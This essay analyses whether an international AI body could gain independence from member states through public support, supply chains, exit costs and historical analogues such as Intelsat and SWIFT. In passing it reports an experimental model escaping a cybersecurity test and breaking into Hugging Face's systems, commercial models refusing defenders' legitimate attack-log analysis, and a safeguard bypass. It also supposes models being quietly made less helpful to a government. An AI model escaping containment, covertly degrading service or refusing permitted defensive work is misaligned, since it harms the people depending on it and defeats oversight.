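A body hoping to win people over with results would want to know how much confidence they already have in organisations like it. *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues, 2021) uses surveys from 2017 to 2019 of about 8,900 people in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. It also surveys 599 people in leading positions in politics, government, business, the media, research and civil society. Everyone rated their confidence in the UN, the WHO, the IMF, the World Bank, the WTO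 and the International Criminal Court from 0 (none at all) to 3 (a great deal).

Average confidence was 1.4 among citizens and 1.8 among elites. The gap was widest for the UN, at 0.6, and it appeared in every country except the Philippines, where citizens were slightly more confident than elites. Only the citizen samples were nationally representative.

A score of 1.4 lies about midway between "not very much" confidence and "quite a lot", so citizens were not hostile to these organisations. But in nearly every setting, differences in trust in domestic institutions were a key part of what explained the gap. People who trusted institutions at home tended to trust international ones too.

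This is a problem for a body that hoped to turn citizens against their own governments, because the people most inclined to trust it might also trust the government it was fighting. The surveys show only an association, and none of the six organisations offered anything like a personal AI doctor, so the pattern might not hold for an AI body. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg later concluded in a book that current levels of legitimacy suggest neither a general crisis of global governance nor a general readiness to expand it.

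Governments could also respond by criticising the body publicly. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* found that negative messages from elites changed citizens' views of international organisations more than positive ones did. Criticism worked whether it concerned an organisation's procedures or its performance, though messages moved opinion less often on the EU and the UN than on the IMF or the WTO. Elites' messages about such organisations also tend to be negative, according to *Legitimacy Politics* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023). A government could therefore do a good deal of damage to the body's public support with a few effective attacks, even if the body worked well.

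### The European Union's experience

The European Union has gone further than any other international organisation in dealing directly with citizens. They have elected its parliament since 1979, and about half of eligible voters took part in 2024. They can live and work in any member state, and they no longer pay extra to use their phones when travelling within the EU. Yet the EU still gets most of its budget from its member states, relies on their officials to apply its laws, and needs all of them to agree before it can change its treaties. French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed constitution in 2005, and it never came into force.

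Scharpf calls the EU a government of governments. Citizens obey EU rules because their own tax offices, courts and agencies enforce them, and if they dislike the rules they vote against their own government. The EU therefore relies on its members' legitimacy. Scharpf thinks it could not easily replace that legitimacy with majority rule of its own, because Europeans have only a weak shared identity and no Europe-wide parties or media for debating its policies.

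The European Central Bank and the EU's Court of Justice more closely resemble an AI body run by its leadership. National governments take no part in their decisions, so Scharpf argues that only good results can justify those decisions. The decisions are also very hard to reverse, because doing so may require a treaty amendment ratified by every member state. An AI body that relied on output legitimacy might therefore be under the least control when its results were worst.

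Public trust in the EU has followed its fortunes to some extent. In the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, 57 per cent of people trusted the EU in spring 2007, before the financial crisis, but only 31 per cent did in 2012, during the euro crisis. Trust had recovered to 52 per cent by spring 2025. The EU survived the years of low trust partly because its legal authority did not depend on its popularity. A body justified only by its results would lack that protection if a model failed badly or a promised cure did not work.

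Benefits do not always produce attachment either. Cornwall was among the British regions that received the most EU development money per person, yet 56.5 per cent of its voters chose to leave in 2016. Poland is a better example of public support working in an international body's favour. The European Commission withheld recovery money from the Polish government because of its changes to the courts. Donald Tusk's opposition promised to get the money released and won enough seats to form a government in 2023. A few months later the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion. Abortion and the cost of living also mattered in that election. The Commission was withholding funds that the member states had agreed to provide, and its pressure worked because voters replaced their national government.

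### Persuasion by AI

The body's models could also argue on its behalf. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, reports four experiments on how persuasive AI is, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the three experiments that measured opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

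The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points. The table compares them with the four main groups of human persuaders on the same scale.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

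The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. After the AI beat them, 43 of the debaters practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

AI seemed to win mainly because it could write more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

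In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The experiment measured actual giving, but the sum at stake was tiny.

The most important qualification is that a single conversation had little lasting effect. In September 2026 the same team went back to the participants. Among those who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months after the first ones.

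Hackenburg and colleagues mention other limits. They paid online volunteers to talk by text with strangers, and people who would avoid such conversations may react differently. An AI also cannot persuade people it cannot reach. The experiments concerned particular policies, not loyalty to an institution, so they apply to an AI body only by analogy. However, people who used the body's models every day might hear its case hundreds of times. The researchers could not test this advantage, and nobody knows whether the small lasting effect of each conversation would add up.

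The body might not need to argue its case. Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever builds the most persuasive models can decide which positions those models will and will not argue for. If a government and the body's leadership both relied on the body's models during a dispute, the leadership could make the models slightly less helpful to the government, and few people would notice.

### Earned and manufactured support

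A poll would record the same approval whether people supported the body for its cures or because its models had persuaded them to. If the cures stopped working, support based on them should fall, but support produced by persuasion might last as long as the persuasion did. This matters to member states because a board could take approval as evidence of good performance when the body's own models had produced it.

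The line between the two is not always sharp. In the donation experiment, the researchers told the AI to give people concrete facts about what their money would achieve, as an honest charity would. An AI body that truthfully told patients how many lives its medicines had saved would be earning its support, even if an AI system wrote the message. Outsiders would need to be able to check its claims, and its critics would need a fair chance to answer them. Buchanan and Keohane ask institutions to meet similar conditions. By their account, successful propaganda could make people believe that an institution was legitimate without giving it any right to rule.

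### What popularity could not supply

A court can require a legal basis for an international body's actions even when they are popular or successful. In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the European Central Bank had not shown its large bond-buying programme to be proportionate, and that the EU's own court had exceeded its powers by approving it. The judges gave the German central bank three months before it would have to stop taking part. Even if the purchases helped the German economy, the court still had to consider whether the treaties allowed them.

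One reply is that courts and governments usually accommodate institutions that work. The European Central Bank supplied documents justifying the programme, the German parliament accepted them, and the purchases continued. A popular AI body could also persuade its members to amend the treaty and give it the powers it lacked. That may be the most realistic use of popularity, but it still requires state consent. A leadership that relied on public support alone would have trouble with banks, suppliers and courts, which would want to know who could lawfully sign for the body.

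The moral objection is that good results do not give anyone, even a kind and competent dictator, the right to rule people who have not agreed to it. Buchanan and Keohane would partly disagree with how this objection treats states. Many governments abuse their own citizens and cannot pass on legitimacy they do not have, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrants a veto over useful institutions. The body could use this argument against a dictatorship that objects to its medicines, but not against a democracy that has withdrawn its consent.

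Forethought's argument about a possible world government has the same problem. Forethought wants everyone to benefit from the first AGI project, but it would have a coalition of democracies govern the project and is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. It argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a far greater gain than moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion. Even if that is right, most of the world's people would receive the benefits but could not vote out the project's leaders if they came to think it was treating them badly.

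## Land, electricity and chips

An AI body with its own income, AI workers and public support would still need data centres on some state's territory and chips that only a few countries can make. Moving the data centres to sea or into orbit would not help much, because ships sail under a state's flag and rockets launch from a state's territory.

### The chip supply chain

Making an AI chip starts with lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. ASML needs a Dutch export licence to ship one abroad, and the Dutch government has never allowed a sale to China. The machines also contain German mirrors and a light source from California, so the German and US governments have some control over them too.

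One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It now also has a factory in Arizona, but most of its advanced production is still in Taiwan. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the fast memory that sits beside them. The finished chips go into data centres, which need permits, a grid connection and cooling.

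The table shows who could cut each link and how soon the body would feel it. The timings are rough judgements.

| Link | Who could cut it | Effect on running computers | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands, or the United States and Germany through parts | None | After a year or more, because existing factories would carry on |
| Chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States | None at first | Within months, once deliveries stop |
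| Permits and grid connections | Host state, or a regional or city government | None | At once for new sites |
| Electricity | Host state | Shutdown within hours or days, when backup fuel runs out | At once |
| Cooling water | Host state or local utility | Shutdown within hours or days at sites that need a steady supply | At once at those sites |

If a government cut off the supply of chips, the body could keep running its existing models, and customers might notice nothing for months, but it could no longer expand. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a body that owned the largest site when deliveries stopped would have half the record capacity after seven months and about an eighth after 21. A monopoly like MAGIC would have no rivals to fall behind, but its progress would slow.

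China has been partly cut off from advanced AI chips for years. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Some chips still get in despite the controls. The same page reports trade data consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. China also had its own chip industry, which an AI body would lack.

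### Where the computers are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent. The data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, though the researchers checked the national shares against other sources. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, puts Europe's share at about 5 per cent. A body that included neither the United States nor China would therefore start with a small share of the world's compute in its members' territory.

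Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, though some of that compute is outside the United States.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the capacity of Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts in November, followed by Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at 824. These estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, less than half of what Belfield expected the largest training run to need by 2030.

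Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts. Its computing capacity is 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### The Texas pause

A host government can interrupt AI development without opposing AI. On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main grid, and no project could go ahead until the audit was finished. The reason, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026), was that requests to connect had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90 per cent of the new requests came from data centres.

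Many of those projects will probably never be built. Regulators put the number actually on hold at 250 to 300, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott's data center construction pause will take 'several months'*. Even so, about a quarter of future US AI infrastructure is planned for Texas, a CNN figure that Bickerton (2026) cites in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*.

The order quickly gave the state more information. When Texas had earlier asked 377 data centre companies about their water and power use, only 28 replied, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Once grid connections were at stake, 93 per cent of 465 projects answered, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The two surveys covered different groups, but the gap is very large. The questions included who owned and controlled each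 project.

The grid order did not affect sites with their own power plants. But in September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres, including the air-pollution permits that a gas-powered site needs. The agency still issued some permits. It resumed permitting on 16 November, after Abbott had lost his re-election campaign to Gina Hinojosa, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. Hinojosa takes office in January 2027 and has promised her own moratorium. A political scientist quoted in La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa* expects that it could apply only to new projects, because the state cannot freeze a site halfway through construction.

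The dispute was mostly about water, electricity bills and local nuisance. An AI body could lose a year of growth over the same complaints. Its treaty would be with the national government, which might not want to fight a popular governor on the body's behalf.

Texas also fits what the economist Raymond Vernon called the obsolescing bargain. An investor can demand good terms before building because it could still go elsewhere, but the host gains bargaining power once the investor has built. Texas gave large data centres a 20-year tax exemption in 2015, and in June 2026 Abbott said the state had to end it. An AI body would have more protection than a mine owner, since it would need new chips every few years and could install the next ones in another country.

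### What a headquarters agreement protects

International organisations try to settle these matters in a headquarters agreement, a treaty with the host state. The 1947 agreement between the UN and the United States bars American officials from entering the UN's New York premises to carry out their duties unless the Secretary-General consents. A separate convention protects the UN's property from search and confiscation.

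The 1947 agreement requires the American authorities to treat the UN's electricity and water needs as equal to those of essential government agencies if an interruption threatens supply. This is easy to do for a group of office buildings, but a data centre that used as much power as San Diego would compete with homes and hospitals in a shortage. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Texas law already makes large new users accept disconnection in a grid emergency.

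No international police force protects an international body's premises if the host state breaks its word. In October 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel must respect the inviolability of the premises of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Israel had banned the agency from operating on territory it regards as its own. In December Israeli police entered UNRWA's compound in East Jerusalem, citing unpaid property taxes, and the next month Israeli crews demolished buildings there. The UN protested but could not keep them out.

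Most host governments keep their promises. They like the prestige and income an organisation brings, and they want other governments to respect their embassies. The United States has never seized the UN's headquarters, even when it refused to pay its UN dues. But it would gain very little by doing so, whereas a data centre running the world's best AI might be the most valuable building in its host country.

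### If a host seized the data centres

Police could occupy a data centre in an afternoon, but using it would be harder because the body might have encrypted the model weights and the engineers might leave.

The Suez Canal suggests that a host country can keep a seized facility running after its foreign staff leave. Egypt nationalised the company that ran the canal in July 1956, and most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through it left in September. Many people expected traffic to stop, but Egyptian pilots and new recruits kept the ships moving. Britain and France then invaded alongside Israel but withdrew under American pressure, and Egypt kept the canal. An international body that had replaced its engineers with AI workers might be even easier to take over, if the AI systems obeyed whoever controlled the building.

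Unlike a canal, however, chips become obsolete in a few years. Taiwan or the Netherlands could refuse to supply the host, and the seized computers would fall behind at the pace described above. The threat of this would be a weak deterrent if the host expected to reach superintelligence within months. The Forethought plan includes its shutdown switches for cases like this.

### Threats of sabotage

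States that host none of the data centres could still damage them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with cyberattacks on training runs and go on to strikes on power plants or data centres. Because every leading project is vulnerable, they argue, each state should hesitate to seek such dominance. The three call this deterrent mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

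An international body that excluded China or Russia could face the same threat. Nuclear-armed members might deter some attacks, but only by extending their protection to the body, which would make it more dependent on them. Friendly countries could also pose threats. Forethought lists cyberattacks and strikes on data centres among the ways some countries might push the United States into a joint project, though it concedes that such demands look very unlikely today.

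Critics doubt that MAIM would work as a deterrent. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments cannot easily tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. They can count buildings and chips, but satellite images don't show improvements in algorithms, so governments might attack too early or too late. The forecaster Peter Wildeford doubts in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that an attack would reliably stop a project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

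These objections weaken the case for MAIM as a source of stability, but they do not make the body safe. Even if an attack came too early or caused only six months' delay, the leadership would still have to ask its members for air defences.

### Whether AI could build its own supply chain

The optimistic argument is that very capable AI might find ways to train and run models on far fewer chips, so the body could do without new ones for a while. The AI could also design better chips, as AI tools already help engineers to do, and later use robots to run factories and build power plants. Without human delays, this work might take much less time than it does now.

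Design is probably the easiest part, though, and the rest has been slow in the past. ASML and its partners needed about two decades to turn extreme ultraviolet lithography into a commercial product. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in 2020 and began production there more than four years later. Data centres take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to build, according to Epoch figures in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

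Suppose, with invented numbers, that an international body needed six years to learn to make lithography machines, four to build a chip factory and two to build a data centre, or 12 years if it did these one after another. If AI let it work twice as fast, this would take six years, and if ten times as fast, a little over one year. Doing the stages at the same time would shorten this further, while a failed prototype would lengthen it. No one knows which speed-up is realistic, because nobody has used AI to build such a supply chain.

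The body would need its suppliers' cooperation until it could make its own chips, since its first robots and factories would contain bought ones. The Netherlands and Taiwan could foresee losing the body as a customer and charge more, or refuse to sell. If the body succeeded, it would no longer depend on these suppliers, but the state hosting its lithography plants, chip factories and power stations would have more to seize.

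### From all members to a few

The body would depend on some of the nine founders in the Forethought plan much more than others. The United States would host half the data centres and is home to the main chip designers. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would have power over the chip supply. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could host some of the remaining data centres, but the body could replace any one of them more easily. Countries that only bought shares later would have a vote but would provide little that the body needed.

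The few powerful states could put pressure on the body at different speeds. The United States could stop half the body's computers within days, while a Dutch refusal to ship chipmaking machines might take more than a year to affect it. Host countries would therefore have more leverage in a sudden crisis, and the chip countries would have more in a long dispute. If these states disagreed, the body's leadership might play them against one another, but it would struggle to defy them all.

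MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make Chinese membership more likely, though Taiwan could apply to join later. Until it joined, the body would depend on a government with no seat on its board for nearly all its chips.

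## The members' own dependence and the cost of leaving

Countries that could cut off an AI body's chips or electricity might hesitate if their own hospitals and tax offices ran on its models. Emerson's two equations imply that a body that needed its members badly could still resist them if they needed it just as badly. A small member that supplies nothing the body cannot get elsewhere might depend on the body and have no power over it.

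### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called "exit", or stay and complain, which he called "voice". A member state can do either, and its complaints carry more weight when it could credibly leave.

If leaving is very easy, however, the members who care most leave first and the complaints stop. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The unhappiest customers switched to lorries and the government covered the railway's losses, so nobody pressed it to improve. An AI body's members might therefore be more vocal if leaving is hard, because their only option would be to argue on the board. But the leadership could listen to them and change nothing.

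Hirschman had argued earlier, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), that a country gains influence over a trading partner when the partner would suffer more from a break in trade. Before the Second World War, Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied under 2 per cent of Germany's imports. A body with dozens of customers would have a similar advantage over each of its smaller customers.

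### What a member would lose

A member's outside option is what it could get if it ended the relationship, and its exit cost is what it would lose by leaving. For a state that uses the body's AI, the exit cost has three parts:

exit cost = lost service + switching cost + (monthly loss without a substitute × months without one)

Lost service means how much worse the substitute is once it works. Switching cost covers new contracts, moving records and retraining staff.

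Suppose a country's hospitals use the body's models to read scans, its tax office uses them to check returns, and its security agency uses them to find weaknesses in government networks. In these invented figures, which cover the 24 months after the country leaves, it loses $2 billion in its hospitals, $1 billion in tax collection and $1 billion in cyber defence for each month it has no AI.

Suppose a rival company sells a model that is four months behind the body's. The hospitals need six months to switch because regulators must test the new system. The tax office needs three months and the security agency two. The older model reads scans and tax returns just as well. But in cyber defence it misses weaknesses that attackers with better models can find, which means a loss of 0.5 a month for the remaining 22 months.

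| Service | Lost service | Switching cost | Time without a substitute | Exit cost with a rival | Exit cost with no rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 0 | 3 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 15 | 51 |
| Tax collection | 0 | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4 | 25 |
| Cyber defence | 22 × 0.5 = 11 | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 14 | 25 |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 17 | 33 | 101 |

If there is no rival, the country goes the whole 24 months without a substitute. The last column assumes that it spends the same amount on switching, but uses the money to rehire people and revive old software. Leaving then costs about three times as much. It would cost still more if the people who knew how to do the work without AI had retired.

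The exit cost also limits how badly the leadership can treat a member. A board policy that cost this country 50 would make leaving worthwhile if the country could turn to a rival, but not otherwise. A member can lower its exit cost in advance by buying some services elsewhere. If this country had used the rival's model in its hospitals from the start, leaving would cost it 18 instead of 33.

### A treaty that forbids the substitute

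Rivals normally appear when a service is profitable, which makes it easier for customers to leave. The proposals for a joint project would deliberately prevent rivals from appearing, through the computing limit in MacAskill's draft treaty or MAGIC's ban on advanced models elsewhere. Supporters of the ban want to end a race in which developers cut corners on safety, but it would also forbid the substitutes that members would need in order to leave.

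The members' dependence on the body would grow over time. They would close their own frontier projects or merge them into the body, and their engineers would move to other work. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models trained under the computing limit could still improve, because better data and methods do not need more computing. The body would have the same improvements and much more computing, so its lead would probably widen.

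Leaving might not free a country from the limit. Under the Forethought plan, a country that left would become a non-member and could lose all trade in AI-related goods if it trained its own replacement, which adds a fourth part to the cost of leaving. This is an inference from the draft's terms, which do not specify how to treat a former member.

Finke considers a single global project, with everyone else still restricted, as one way to relax a treaty that limits AI training. Finke doubts that many states would want to create such a project, because it could become powerful compared with any one signatory.

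The United States has most of the world's AI compute on its territory and could restart its own frontier training fairly quickly after leaving, but New Zealand could not. A monopoly clause that bans members from frontier training would therefore weaken the smaller members' alternatives to membership far more than those of the United States.

### How much notice

How long a member must wait to leave also matters, and Finke bases the wait on the time it takes to build a data centre. The proposed treaty caps the computing used for training. If a country outside it that had been far behind obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and started building a data centre for them, the signatories would need time to leave the treaty and stay ahead. The fastest construction plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest build so far took about four. Finke recommends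 four months' notice, since a longer wait might let the outsider catch up while the cap still applied.

Most treaties require more than four months' notice of withdrawal. The Paris climate agreement requires a year, and four months is at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers compared. The right notice period would be shorter if construction became faster. If no country outside the treaty could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty with no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies the right.

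Finke's four months' notice would protect signatories from an outsider, but a country leaving an AI body needs continued service during the notice period while it finds a substitute. In the invented example, four more months of service would reduce the exit cost from 33 to 19 if there was a rival, and from 101 to 85 if there was none. The reduction is similar in both cases, but the country with no rival still faces a huge loss when the notice ends. At the fastest pace on record, four months would be just enough to build a data centre, leaving no time to train a model to run in it.

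Governments seem to need more time to leave an international body than they expect. The European Union allows two years for withdrawal, but Britain, which gave notice in March 2017, needed three extensions. It left in January 2020 and kept its existing trading terms until the end of that year.

### Intelsat and the return of outside options

Intelsat, MacAskill's model for the joint project, shows how members of an international monopoly can recover the ability to leave. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) covers its early history.

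In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to a global communications satellite system. He wanted a success against the Soviet Union in space, and American officials feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company under government influence. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to set up Intelsat.

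Votes depended on expected use of the system, so the United States had 60.1 per cent. New members could take no more than 17 per cent between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Comsat managed the satellites. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival, but their technology was not good enough, so they negotiated the best terms they could. They accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate, because everyone expected the American lead to shrink.

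Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969. The United States also controlled the rockets. When France and Germany built two satellites, called Symphonie, the Americans agreed to launch them only if the two countries did not use them commercially. European governments then paid for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

The renegotiation began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems. Domestic satellites competed with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones, such as Europe's Eutelsat, in the 1980s. In the 1990s Intelsat lost much of its telephone traffic to fibre-optic cables.

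Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries. Its rules against price discrimination then forced it to cut them in poor countries too, where it could have charged much more. With the Cold War over, the United States also cared less about providing satellites to the developing world. The rich members stopped supporting the organisation in its old form, and it became a private company in 2001.

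For more than a decade Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communication, but most of the resulting power went to the United States through its votes and Comsat. Other members regained influence once they had alternatives to Intelsat. An AI body might not follow the same path, because satellite technology spread to other countries, and a ban on frontier training is meant to prevent AI from spreading that way. Forethought also suggests that Washington may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control if it expects its lead in AI to grow.

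### SWIFT and the governments behind it

Banks find it much harder to leave SWIFT than countries found it to leave Intelsat. The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks, carries the payment instructions that banks send each other but doesn't hold any money. Banks from 15 countries founded it in 1973, and it now links more than 11,000 institutions. A bank joins because all the others have, so a competitor with better software but few members would be of little use.

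SWIFT is indispensable, but that alone has not made it one of the most powerful organisations in the world. Its management long held that it was a neutral carrier and that sanctions were a matter for governments and banks, but governments intervened anyway.

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed payment records from SWIFT, which kept copies of its messages at a data centre in the United States. Europeans objected when newspapers revealed this in 2006. SWIFT later opened a centre in Switzerland so that it no longer had to store messages sent within Europe in the United States.

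In early 2012 the US Congress was preparing penalties against SWIFT and its directors if it kept serving sanctioned Iranian banks. In March the European Union prohibited SWIFT from serving them, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks within days. It reconnected most of them in 2016, after the nuclear agreement with Iran.

In 2018 the United States left that agreement and demanded that SWIFT cut the banks off again. This time the European Union opposed the sanctions and had a law forbidding European companies to comply with them. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

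In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union ordered SWIFT to drop seven Russian banks. It spared Gazprombank, through which Europeans paid for Russian gas, because a full cut-off would have hurt Europeans too. Russia had begun building its own messaging system after threats in 2014 to cut it off, and China started its own payment system in 2015, but neither has replaced SWIFT.

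*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that when a network has one central point, a government with legal authority over that point can spy on the network's other users or shut them out. Because SWIFT's customers could hardly leave, Washington and Brussels gained this power over them.

An AI body with treaty immunities would be harder to sue or fine than SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative. But the American threat in 2012 extended to SWIFT's directors personally. Some directors of an AI body would probably have bank accounts, homes or relatives in the strongest member states, which could expose them to similar pressure.

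### Losing access to a leading model in 2026

Governments can already cut off AI services in a similar way. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the government had not given details of its security concern and appeared to be responding to a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, a weakness Anthropic considered minor.

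*What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) says the company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond. Few organisations suffered much, because Fable 5 was only days old and Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of partners. *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* (Financial Express) reports that Indian companies and government agencies had received early access to Mythos that month to assess it for cybersecurity work. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes in *When the plug gets pulled* that African governments had no part in the dispute and could not appeal.

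Customers had to wait until 1 July to regain access. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic restored it after adding safeguards that send some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Some users then complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions. Bove (2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. So customers got back a slightly different product, on terms that Washington had negotiated.

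The order made no distinction between allies and other countries. Washington decides which NATO members may use the models most capable of hacking, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026) adds that the European Union joined an American pact on AI supply chains while the White House was restricting European access to frontier models. Europe controls things that American AI companies need, including ASML's machines, but it signed without first getting the restrictions lifted.

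A customer with alternatives can treat a supplier differently. In February the Pentagon wanted a version of Anthropic's model without the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, so the department and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other American companies sell frontier models.

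The June order also made governments want substitutes. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said it was never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). In the House of Lords, a British minister spoke of developing "technologies that no one else can do without", as Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports. *Autonomy Imperative*, a commentary in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, notes that other countries denied India technology after its 1974 nuclear test and that each denial eventually pushed it to build its own. An AI body that cut off one member could expect others to look for substitutes, unless the treaty forbade them to do so.

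### How good the substitutes are

The most accessible substitutes are open-weight models, because a government can run them on its own computers and nobody can recall the copies later.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, needed an outside option in July 2026, after an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the company's systems. Its security team asked commercial models to analyze records of the attack, but the models refused because the records contained malicious code and the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. OpenMined promotes its own technology for checking such requests, but the episode shows that an outside option can be useful without matching the best model.

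Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. The rival in the worked example would therefore be about as good as today's open-weight models for hospitals and tax collection. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, so the country's losses there would be larger than in the example.

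The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But its private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose technical faults lower the models' scores.

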